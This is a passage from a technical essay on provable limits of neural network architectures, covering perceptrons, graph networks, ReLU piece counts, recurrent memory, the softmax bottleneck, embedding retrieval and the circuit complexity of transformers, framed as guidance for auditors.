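No patch reaches both ends, so each detector's score depends on at most one of the links. The total is therefore a constant plus one number for the left link and one for the right, so the totals for the two connected drawings have the same sum as those for the two disconnected ones. No threshold can separate the two pairs, for the same reason that no single threshold gate computes exclusive-or. The proof allows any number of detectors, each computing any function of its patch, so replacing every detector with a deep network doesn't help.

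The proof no longer works if the drawings have no holes, because in both disconnected drawings the links turn two of the bars into a ring. Doroudi recalls in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that Minsky and Papert were at first surprised that perceptrons can detect connectedness when a picture is guaranteed to have no holes. One way is to count the black pixels, subtract the number of pairs of black pixels that share a side, and add the number of all-black 2 × 2 squares. The result is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, and each term can be computed from patches no larger than 2 × 2.

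Minsky later described a deeper theorem from *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Seymour Papert. Under this theorem, a network whose detectors can take pixels from anywhere in the picture still needs either one detector that takes in the whole picture or exponentially many smaller ones.

The local-patch limit still applies to any image classifier that only adds up patch scores, so such a classifier cannot tell whether an arbitrary drawing larger than its patches is in one piece. An auditor could not apply this limit to a network with enough layers for a single unit to receive input from the whole picture.

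### Symmetry

Graph networks take a set of nodes and links as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the common message-passing design, each node has a vector. At every layer, one shared function combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. A final function combines the vectors of all the nodes, ignoring their order.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) compares graph neural networks with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, an older procedure for telling two graphs apart. The test starts by giving every node the same colour, or one colour for each type of node. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same colour before and their neighbours had the same collection of colours. If the graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, the graphs are different. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

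Message-passing networks cannot tell apart any two graphs that this test cannot. *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) explains that the nodes in two such graphs receive the same messages in every round, so the network computes the same vectors and the same final result for both.

The simplest example is a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours. All twelve nodes start with the same vector and receive two copies of their shared vector in each layer, so they stay identical after any number of layers. The last function therefore receives the same six equal vectors for either graph, and the network gives the same output for both. This is true for any width, depth, activation functions and weights. Rounding doesn't change the result, because the order in which a computer adds six equal numbers cannot affect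 the total.

The ring is connected and has no triangles, while the other graph is disconnected and has two triangles. A message-passing network therefore cannot, in general, decide whether a graph is connected or count its triangles. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that these networks also cannot distinguish some chemically different molecules. Decalin and bicyclopentyl are a well-known pair with the same formula, C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings with a bond between them. Each molecule has two carbons bonded to three other carbons each, four carbons next to those two, and four further away, so the colours match in every round. A network that receives only the atoms and bonds must predict the same boiling point for both.

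The limit is exact because *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* also shows that a suitably built network can separate every pair of graphs that the test separates. The test separates most graphs, and the main exceptions are regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours.

A small change to the input can remove the limit. If each node has a random label, for example, the twelve nodes no longer start out identical. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, instead changed the architecture to work with groups of nodes, which makes it strictly more powerful but requires more computation. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, storing a vector for every pair takes a million vectors instead of a thousand. An auditor who wants to use the symmetry limit therefore has to check both what data the system attaches to each node and how its layers work.

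### Counting linear pieces

If a ReLU network takes a single number x as input, the graph of its output consists of straight pieces. With L hidden layers of w units each, the graph has at most (w + 1)^L pieces.

To see this, take a stretch of the input line on which every output of one layer is a straight-line function of x. Each unit in the next layer forms a weighted sum of these outputs, which is also a straight line and so crosses zero at most once. The unit's ReLU can add at most one bend, at that crossing. The layer's w units together add at most w bends, which cut the stretch into at most w + 1 parts. The whole line starts as one stretch, and each layer multiplies the number of stretches by at most w + 1. The output unit only takes a weighted sum, so it creates no new bends.

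*Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) uses a similar induction with two rules from Matus Telgarsky. The sum of two functions has at most as many pieces as the two functions combined, and their composition has at most the product of their numbers of pieces. Since a ReLU has two pieces, these rules alone give an upper bound of (2w)^L pieces.

Telgarsky's best-known example, from *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), is a sawtooth. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds it from the hat function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. If this output is fed into a second copy of the hat, the second copy rises and falls once while the first is rising and again while the first is falling. The result has two teeth and four linear pieces. Composing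 n copies gives 2ⁿ pieces with n layers of only two units each.

Twenty copies use 40 units and give 2²⁰ pieces, about a million. The bound gives the number of units a shallower network would need to compute the same function.

| Hidden layers | Units needed in each layer | Units needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 31 | 124 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |

At x = k/2²⁰, where k is a whole number, this sawtooth is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units computes a function with at most 1,001 linear pieces, and its yes-or-no answer can change at most once on each. As k increases through the 20-bit numbers, the answers therefore form at most 1,002 unbroken runs. Odd and even numbers alternate, so within a run the network gets at most one more number right than wrong. It therefore correctly classifies at most 50.05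 percent of the numbers as odd or even, whatever its weights.

The limit depends on how the network receives the number. If each of the 20 binary digits has its own input, a single unit can copy the last digit.

The bound rules out nothing for modern networks. A ReLU network with 100 layers of 10,000 units could have about 10⁴⁰⁰ pieces, while a 64-bit number has fewer than 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Even two layers of 255 units allow 65,536 pieces, one for every value of a 16-bit input. The bound does not apply to networks that use GELU or SwiGLU, because these functions have no straight pieces to count.

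Real networks may have far fewer pieces than the bound allows. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* counts the flat regions of two randomly initialised networks with two inputs. One has two layers of ten units and 114 regions, and the other has five layers of five units and 110 regions. The same layer-by-layer argument, applied to lines cutting up a plane, gives upper bounds of 3,136 and about a million. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the sawtooth needs weights whose size, by a suitable measure, grows exponentially with the number of folds, at any depth. But a limit that relies on the weights being small no longer follows from the architecture alone. The architecture excludes only rapid alternation along a single numerical input, and only for small, shallow ReLU networks.

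### Fixed memory

Some language models read text one token at a time and keep only a fixed amount of information about what they have read, called the state. Older recurrent networks and newer state space models such as Mamba both work this way. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how well any such model can copy text.

A state of b bits has 2^b possible values. Once the model has finished reading, the state determines everything it writes next, so it can reproduce at most 2^b different strings. There are D^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the model reproduces a random one with probability at most 2^b/D^L. This bound holds for any number of weights and any amount of time spent updating the state.

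Jelassi and colleagues consider a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each random token carries about 15.6 bits, so the 32,000 bits of state can hold about 2,050 tokens. With 2,100 random tokens, only about 50 more, the chance of a perfect copy is below 1 in 2⁷⁸⁰.

The same counting argument applies to lookup. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, so this model cannot read a list of 1,000 people's numbers and then reliably give whichever one is requested. If the question comes before the list, though, the model needs to store only one number. The same state could also hold much more ordinary prose than random tokens, because prose is far more predictable.

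The limit does not apply to a standard transformer, because it stores data for every token it has read. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies random strings with high probability and whose width grows only with the logarithm of the string length. At each step, the transformer finds where the last few tokens it wrote appeared earlier and outputs the token that followed them there.

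Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention. If any attention layer can draw on all earlier tokens, the stored data grow with the text and the limit no longer applies. If every attention layer has a window, the recurrent memory and the window contents together form a state of fixed size. That state can be very large. For example, if 32 attention layers each store 2,048 16-bit numbers for each of the last 4,096 tokens, they hold 4.3 billion bits in total, enough for about 275 million random tokens. A model with only those windowed layers has a much tighter limit, because its missing connections prevent anything more than 131,040 tokens back from affecting the next token.

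Models can also fail long before they run out of memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. A string of 300 random letters carries about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 32-bit numbers, so the size of Mamba's state does not explain the difference. The memory limit rules out only verbatim recall of more random data than the state can hold, and it no longer applies if a program lets the model reread the text.

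### The width of the output layer

At the end of a forward pass, a language model has a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector of d numbers, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with h. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score.

We can put the scores for any collection of contexts into a table, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Every row is a combination of the same d rows, one for each coordinate of h, so the rank of the table is at most d, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) notes. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) draws the consequence. If the table of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context. (The extra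 1 is there because adding the same number to all the scores in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

In a game with 5,000 words and 5,000 contexts, where each context makes a different word half as likely as the others, the table of log-probabilities has rank 5,000. A model of width 2,560 therefore cannot get all 5,000 distributions exactly right, though it may come close.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives a more natural example. In many trained models, the vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" lie roughly at the corners of a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the scores of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man" in every context. Each pair's probabilities then have the same product, so the model can never give both "king" and "woman" more than 25 percent, even in a sentence where one of those two words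 must come next.

That example depends on the trained vectors, but some relation of this kind exists whatever the model's weights are. For any d + 2 tokens, there are multipliers, not all zero, that sum to zero and make the multiplied vectors sum to zero. These conditions are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists. The tokens with positive multipliers form one group, and those with negative multipliers form another. If each token is weighted by the size of its multiplier, the two groups have the same average vector, and therefore the same average score in every context. The model can never score all of one group above all of the other. The existence of two such groups is Radon's theorem, a 1921 result in geometry.

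In a model of width d, the smaller group has at most (d + 2)/2 tokens. If the width is 2,560, no choice of weights therefore lets the model rank every possible set of 1,281 tokens above the rest of its vocabulary. Which sets are impossible depends on the weights.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a width of 2 is enough to make any single token the most likely, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Placing the token vectors around a circle and pointing h at the desired token makes that token the most likely, and lengthening h raises its probability. This limit therefore does not affect a model that always outputs its most likely token. The output layer does rule out some exact probability distributions and some very large sets of leading tokens, but neither corresponds to a capability that an auditor is likely to worry about.

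### Which sets of documents a retriever can return

Search systems based on embeddings use the same arithmetic. One network turns each document into a vector of d numbers, another does the same for the query, and the system returns the k documents with the highest inner products. Applying Radon's theorem to documents instead of tokens shows that a system with 1,024 dimensions cannot return every possible set of 513 documents from a collection of 1,539 or more. This holds however large the networks that produce the vectors are.

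Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argued that such limits already affect search engines in use. The first version of their paper relied on sign rank, which Forster had used to bound threshold circuits. If a table has +1 for each relevant pair of query and document and −1 for every other pair, the embeddings need as many dimensions as the table's sign rank, or one fewer.

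For small sets, however, the sign rank is small. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that 2k dimensions are enough to return any k documents from a collection of any size. For k = 2, we can give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 3 and 7, we use the query (420, −142, 20, −1). Document t then scores 441 − (t − 3)²(t − 7)², so documents 3 and 7 both score 441 and all the others score less. Document 4, for instance, scores 432. The same method works for any pair. By Radon's theorem, 2k is the exact minimum once there are at least 3k documents.

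This construction needs very precise arithmetic. With a million documents, t⁴ reaches 10²⁴, while the gap between the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant document can be as small as 1. Separating them takes about 80 binary digits, but a 64-bit floating-point number has only 53. Real systems usually store vectors at much lower precision. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, found that reducing the precision of a model's numbers changed 14 to 46 percent of its top search results even when its classification accuracy held up. The top result is guaranteed to stay first only if its score exceeds the next by more than twice the largest rounding error.

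Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank argument to an appendix and proved a different bound, which assumes that every relevant document outscores every irrelevant one by some minimum gap. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the gap is 0.2. Two queries with different sets of relevant documents of the same size must then rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, each by at least 0.2, so the queries must be at least 0.2 apart. Balls of radius 0.1 around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius 1.1. In d dimensions the large ball has 11^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most 11^d such sets. Representing every set of 1,000 documents from a billion therefore takes at least 6,177 dimensions, while the largest models in research use about 4,096.

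That figure overstates the role of dimension. Wang and colleagues also showed that, for sets of k documents in a large collection, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for all sets of more than about 25 documents. For sets of 25 documents from a billion, the volume argument requires only 192 dimensions, which almost every deployed model has. For sets of 1,000 documents, the largest possible gap is about 0.03, and the same formula then gives about 3,560 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that getting close to the best possible gap takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection, so for a given k the requirement grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection.

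Weller and colleagues also tried to measure the limit. They removed the networks and trained the vectors directly to return every pair of documents in a collection. For each dimension, they increased the number of documents until training failed. From the results, they extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions suffice for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million. But Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective, the sigmoid loss, and needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. (The minimum is 2k, here four, for plain inner products, and one more for vectors of length 1.) The sigmoid loss also produced wider gaps, which counts against Weller and colleagues' suggestion that their own objective needs more dimensions because it trains for the widest gap. The extrapolated figures are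 therefore limits of one training method, and an auditor cannot use them as limits of the architecture.

To test real systems, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?". Each query has exactly two relevant documents, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair of 46 of the documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. When the search included only those 46 documents, the best embedding model still placed fewer than 60 percent of the relevant documents in its top two. BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching method, placed 97.8 percent in its top two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with the 46 documents in its prompt.

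S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that a lack of dimensions cannot explain these failures. Each query has two answers, so five dimensions are enough, and the tested models have at least 1,024. S and colleagues attribute the failures to unfamiliar data. When they trained embedding models on part of such data and tested them on the rest, the share of answers in the top ten rose from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8 percent, but their training examples used none of the attributes in the test.

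Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two explanations. They kept the document vectors of an existing model fixed and, for each query, searched for the vector that would rank the relevant documents highest. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such vectors could retrieve more than 95 percent of the relevant documents, while the networks that turn queries into vectors rarely retrieved more than half. On LIMIT, one of these networks performed much worse after training than its architecture allowed. It learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the relevant documents for new ones.

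The dimension limit applies only to systems that use one vector per document. Some retrievers store several, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) gives explicit collections of queries and documents that these retrievers can rank correctly at polynomial size, while a single vector would need exponentially many dimensions. An ordinary embedding retriever's architecture means it cannot return every combination of more than d/2 documents. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say in advance which types of combination will fail. For any particular set of documents, some choice of vectors ranks exactly that set at the top, so the limit never shows that a search tool is unable to find a given document.

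## What one forward pass of a transformer cannot compute

The memory limit on recurrent models does not apply to a standard transformer. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text increases the amount of computation it does in parallel but not the number of sequential steps. Most of the known limits on a single forward pass come from this fixed number of steps. At the size of a deployed model, none of these limits rules out a task an auditor would ask about.

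### How attention moves information

Each layer updates every token's vector in two stages. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and then a small feedforward network processes each vector separately.

An attention head working at token i gives each token j it can see a score s_ij, which depends only on the two tokens' vectors. It then outputs the weighted average

(Σ_j e^(s_ij) v_j) / (Σ_j e^(s_ij)),

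where v_j is a vector computed from token j. A layer runs many heads in parallel. Attention is the only operation that carries information between tokens, and all that a head delivers is one sum divided by another.

### Simulating a transformer with threshold gates

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer's forward pass can be computed in TC0 if the number of layers is fixed and each token's vector has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. About log n bits are enough to store a token's position in the text.

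The proof replaces each part of a layer with a circuit. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store a table of its outputs with about n^c gates in three layers. With 1,000 tokens and 20-bit vectors, the table has about a million rows. This works for any function, so one table can replace the entire feedforward network, whatever its weights and activation functions. Another table gives the attention score for a pair of tokens. It has n^(2c) rows because it takes two vectors as input, and the circuit contains a copy for every pair.

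Tables can't compute the sums, because a table covering all n terms of a sum would be exponentially large. But threshold circuits can add n such numbers in a constant number of layers. This is the only step that needs threshold gates, since AND, OR and NOT gates are enough for the tables.

If the addition circuit has depth a, each transformer layer becomes 9 + 2a circuit layers, and a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. This depth does not depend on n, and the number of gates is polynomial in n, so the circuits are in TC0.

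The tables would be impractically large for a real model. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers has 131,072 bits, so its table would have 2^131,072 rows. Wide vectors need circuits that carry out the arithmetic instead. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) notes that David Chiang extended the TC0 result in 2025 to precision that grows polynomially with n.

### Tasks that would be out of reach if TC0 differs from NC1

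If TC0 is smaller than NC1, which nobody has proved, no transformer of this kind can track five cups through shuffle sequences of every length or evaluate every nested Boolean formula, such as (1 AND (0 OR NOT 1)) OR (1 AND 1). Both problems are complete for NC1. Weaker conjectures are enough to rule out harder tasks.

| Task | A fixed-depth transformer fails at some length if |
|---|---|
| Track five cups through a list of shuffles | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
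| Evaluate a nested Boolean formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether a path joins two points of an undirected graph | TC0 ≠ L (problems solvable with logarithmic memory) |
| Decide whether a list of if–then rules is consistent | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether any assignment satisfies a list of conditions | TC0 ≠ NP |

The first conjecture implies all the others, because each class in the right-hand column contains the ones above it. All of them are open.

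None of these results gives the input length at which the model first fails, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that such a transformer may easily solve all these problems when the input is short.

### Hard attention and parity

Some theorists study a simplified model called unique hard attention, in which each head copies only the vector of the highest-scoring token, or of the leftmost one if several tie. Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that no such transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. As in the restriction arguments for threshold circuits, Hahn fixes some of the input. He picks a few symbols that attract the attention of the first layer's heads, then does the same for each later layer. The output then depends on only a constant number of the inputs left free, whereas parity depends on all of them.

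Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) showed in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that the hard-attention transformers they studied can compute only functions in AC0, the class computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is not in AC0, so these transformers cannot compute it. The result holds even if the vectors contain arbitrary real numbers and the feedforward networks compute arbitrary functions.

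Unlimited precision does not help, because each head copies from only one token, which limits how many different vectors can occur. With H heads, a token's vector depends on at most H + 1 of the original tokens after one layer, and on at most (H + 1)^k after k layers. This number does not grow with the input length n, so only polynomially many vectors are possible, and a circuit can refer to each by a short label. The circuit can then find the highest score without counting, by checking that no other token has a label with a higher score.

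A small change to the rule for ties removes the limit. If a head averages all the tokens that tie for the top score, it can measure what fraction of the input bits are 1, and so compute a majority vote, which is also outside AC0.

Deployed models use softmax attention, which also averages. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a softmax transformer that computes parity without error. This can be done with two attention layers. In the first, the last token attends equally to every token, which gives it the fraction of 1s and hence their number m. In the second, it attends to the token at position m, whose position code records whether m is odd. To select that token, the attention score at position j is made proportional to 2mj − j², which is highest at j = m. Multiplying the scores by a large constant puts nearly all the weight there.

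Hahn showed that a softmax transformer's confidence on parity tends to fall as the input grows, because attention averages over the input and one bit among n has little effect on the average. Chiang and Cholak showed that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, can restore the confidence to any desired level.

### Composing two functions in one layer

The limits with explicit formulas in the rest of this section are proved without assuming any conjecture. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The answer is f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. In the formal problem, f and g are arbitrary functions on a set of n items.

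In the proof, three people each hold a different part of the prompt. Faye has the list for f, Grace has the list for g, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace know the question is about John, but they can't talk to each other. Xavier has to work out the answer from what they send.

Suppose a single attention layer could answer the question at the token "John". For each head, Faye would add up her tokens' contributions to the top and bottom of the fraction and send Xavier both sums. The top is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the head, and the bottom is one number. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye sends H(d + 1)p bits. Grace does the same, and Xavier adds everything up, divides, and finishes the layer's computation.

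Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to work for every possible mother. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and telling them apart takes n log n bits. If H(d + 1)p is smaller than that, two different functions lead Faye to send the same message. They disagree about someone's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier gets the answer wrong for one of them. A single layer therefore fails whenever

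n log n > H(d + 1)p.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of width 128. At 16 bits per number, one layer can carry 64 × 129 × 16 = 132,096 bits from Faye to Xavier. The bound takes effect when n reaches about 9,950, because 9,950 × log₂ 9,950 is about 132,100. If the hardware keeps the running sums in 32 bits, as it often does for accuracy, this threshold for n rises to about 18,600.

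The prompt would then need 9,950 sentences for each of the two functions. At ten tokens per sentence, that is about 199,000 tokens, which exceeds the model's context window of 131,072. The limit falls within the window only if the prompt is more compact.

Unlike the exclusive-or proof, this one also gives a lower bound on the average error. If the layer falls short by R bits, it answers at least a fraction R/(3n log n) of random questions wrongly. For n = 20,000 at 16 bits, that is at least 18 percent, but for n just above 9,950 the bound is close to zero.

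Peng and colleagues remark that g hardly matters in the proof. A single layer has the same difficulty with "where was Einstein born?" if it must answer at the question mark, because the vector there does not yet contain Einstein's name. Two layers solve the problem, since the first can fetch the name of John's mother and the second can use it to look up her profession. The bound therefore applies only to transformers with one attention layer, and Llama has 80.

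For one very small layer, the limit is exact to the bit. Chakrabarti and colleagues study the task of checking whether two strings are equal. With p bits of precision, a single head that outputs one number carries two p-bit numbers, a numerator and a denominator, from one string's tokens to the answer. Checking two m-bit strings takes m bits of communication, so a head with 15 bits of precision carries only 30 bits and cannot compare 31-bit strings. With 16 bits it can, if the designer feeds in the strings in a suitable form. An auditor of a model this small would have to know the precision exactly.

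### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for more than one layer that does not rest on a conjecture. Their task is a chain of L look-ups. Each step's table takes the previous step's answer, together with part of a final query, and gives the next answer. They proved that a transformer with L layers and a causal mask cannot solve the task if

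Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt.

The task exploits the causal mask by listing the tables in reverse order. The table for the last step comes first in the prompt, so its tokens can't use the answers to earlier steps. Only later tokens can compute the chain of steps, and each layer lets them attend to the tables one more time.

After each layer, the proof keeps a large set of possible contents for the early tables that all send the same messages to the later tokens. After L layers, the set still contains two versions of the last step's table that require different answers, but the final token gives the same output for both. To keep the set large enough, each table in the prompt must be far longer than the one after it. These requirements multiply, so every extra layer divides the exponent by 16.

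For Llama's dimensions, Hdp is 64 × 128 × 16 = 131,072, or 2¹⁷.

| Layers | Exponent of n | Prompt length at which the bound takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 2²⁷² tokens |
| 2 | 1/256 | 2^4,352 tokens |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 2^69,632 tokens |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | 2^1,114,112 tokens |
| 80 | 1/2³²⁰ | a number with about 10⁹⁷ digits |

Even the first entry exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, estimated at around 10⁸⁰. The proof's parameters allow somewhat shorter prompts, but at two layers they still require more than 2^2,000 tokens. Adding one layer also removes the limit, because L + 1 layers can solve the L-step task with a width that grows only as a power of log n.

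The theorem does not cover encoders, which are transformers without a causal mask. They can solve the same task in about log L layers. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar bound for encoders would prove a far stronger limit on threshold circuits than any now known. The best known lower bounds on the number of wires in deep threshold circuits are only slightly above n, while a circuit that simulates one attention layer needs about n² wires to compare every pair of tokens.

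There has been little progress on the transformer bound since. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a more general function that shallow quantum circuits can compute, but the extended bound is polynomially weaker.

The corresponding bound for state space models falls much more slowly with depth. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, proved that a model with L layers can compose L + 3 functions on N items only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³, where d is the number of values in each layer's state and p is the number of bits per value. A whole block of text changes the state by a single affine map, which takes about d² numbers to describe. For 64 layers with 1,000 16-bit values each, the bound rules out this composition only above about 4 × 10¹² items if the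 hidden constant is 1, which is still far longer than any prompt.

### Adding depth as the input grows

The TC0 result assumes that the number of layers is fixed regardless of input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the depth grow very slowly with input length instead. They proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track the cups through n shuffles, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same number of layers is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading the input once.

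Each round merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which halves the number that remain, and takes four transformer layers.

This gives a guarantee for models of fixed depth. With 32 layers, some choice of weights can track the cups through 64 shuffles. With 80 layers, some choice can track them through 262,144, which is twice the number of tokens in Llama's context window. The construction uses averaging hard attention and needs enough precision to tell positions apart, so it does not quite match a real model. Still, it means that a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 would not by itself rule out cup tracking for an 80-layer transformer at any length it accepts. The figure of 64 shuffles for 32 layers is only a lower bound, since a different construction might do better.

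Merrill and Sabharwal also show that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph of n points. Each of the ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds uses two layers and doubles the length of the paths the network has checked. Eighty layers would be enough for about two billion points, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, so a window of 131,072 tokens has room for only about 50 points.

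Adding width to a transformer is a poor substitute for adding layers, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n.

### Padding

Blank tokens after the input, known as padding, give a transformer more room to work in parallel. For example, with n³ blank tokens after an input of n tokens, each blank token can check a different set of three positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which simple rules generate the circuit for each input length. Their model uses averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision.

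Padded transformers match this version of TC0 exactly, so proving a stronger limit on them would also prove something new about threshold circuits. For instance, a proof that padded transformers cannot track the cups would separate this version of TC0 from NC1.

The match also gives one limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent if a very simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. A fixed transformer of this type corresponds to such a family of circuits, so it must fail to compute the permanent at some matrix size, whatever its depth, weights or padding. The theorem doesn't establish which size, and it doesn't apply if a developer trains a new model for longer inputs.

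In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) checked which details of the architecture affect these results. Each token's vector must have at least on the order of log n bits in total to tell n positions apart. Above that minimum, padded transformers of fixed depth match TC0 if the precision of each number grows at all with n, and only AC0 if it stays constant. It makes no difference whether attention is softmax or averaging hard attention, how wide the model is, or whether precision grows faster than log n. Repeating a block of layers more times on longer inputs raises the power in both cases. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as additional workspace and repetition as additional sequential depth.

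The number of layers also limits what constant-precision transformers can compute. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that for every depth, transformers of some greater depth can solve more problems, even with padding. The proof needs no conjecture because Johan Håstad had shown that deeper AC0 circuits can compute more than shallower ones of polynomial size. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves a similar result for another fixed-precision model, in which every added layer increases what the model can compute.

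### Applying growth results to a model of fixed size

TC0 and AC0 describe infinite families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length. To place a single deployed model in either class, an auditor must first decide how the model would grow as its inputs get longer.

Suppose Llama's developers kept doubling its context window. If they kept 16-bit arithmetic, the family of models would be in AC0 and would eventually fail at parity. If they added a bit of precision with each doubling, the family would be in TC0, which contains parity but probably not cup tracking. If they also added four layers with each doubling, the family could track the cups at every length. The present model is the first member of all three families, so its abilities at 131,072 tokens don't depend on which one its developers choose.

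The AC0 limit on parity excludes little at this size. AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the parity of a million bits by taking the exclusive-or of ten bits at a time. This takes six rounds, each using a two-layer table with 512 AND gates per group of ten. The whole circuit has 12 layers and about 57 million gates, not counting the NOT gates. Converting an 80-layer transformer into an AC0 circuit gives many more than 12 layers, so we can't use the conversion to prove that the transformer fails on a million bits.

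Fixed precision can still cause problems at prompt lengths well below those where the theory guarantees them, because a single 16-bit coordinate cannot hold an exact count of up to 131,072 tokens. But a designer can split the count across coordinates, as with the sigmoid network for parity, and Llama's vectors have 8,192 of them. To prove from the number format's precision that a model cannot do a task, an auditor would have to rule out every such arrangement. For models with more than one layer, the one general theorem that does this applies only once prompts reach the lengths in Chen and colleagues' bound.

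## Step-by-step text, loops and the depth of hidden computation

The limits on a single forward pass apply to a model that must answer immediately. Most language models in use can write a chain of thought, intermediate text that they read back before answering. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working on a hard maths problem. Each pass still has a fixed number of layers, but the text joins many passes into one long computation.

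Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a model could have one token for each. After every shuffle it writes the token for the current arrangement, and the next pass computes the new arrangement from only that token and the next shuffle. A million shuffles therefore take a million tokens but no extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 85 layers to process the same million shuffles in a single pass.

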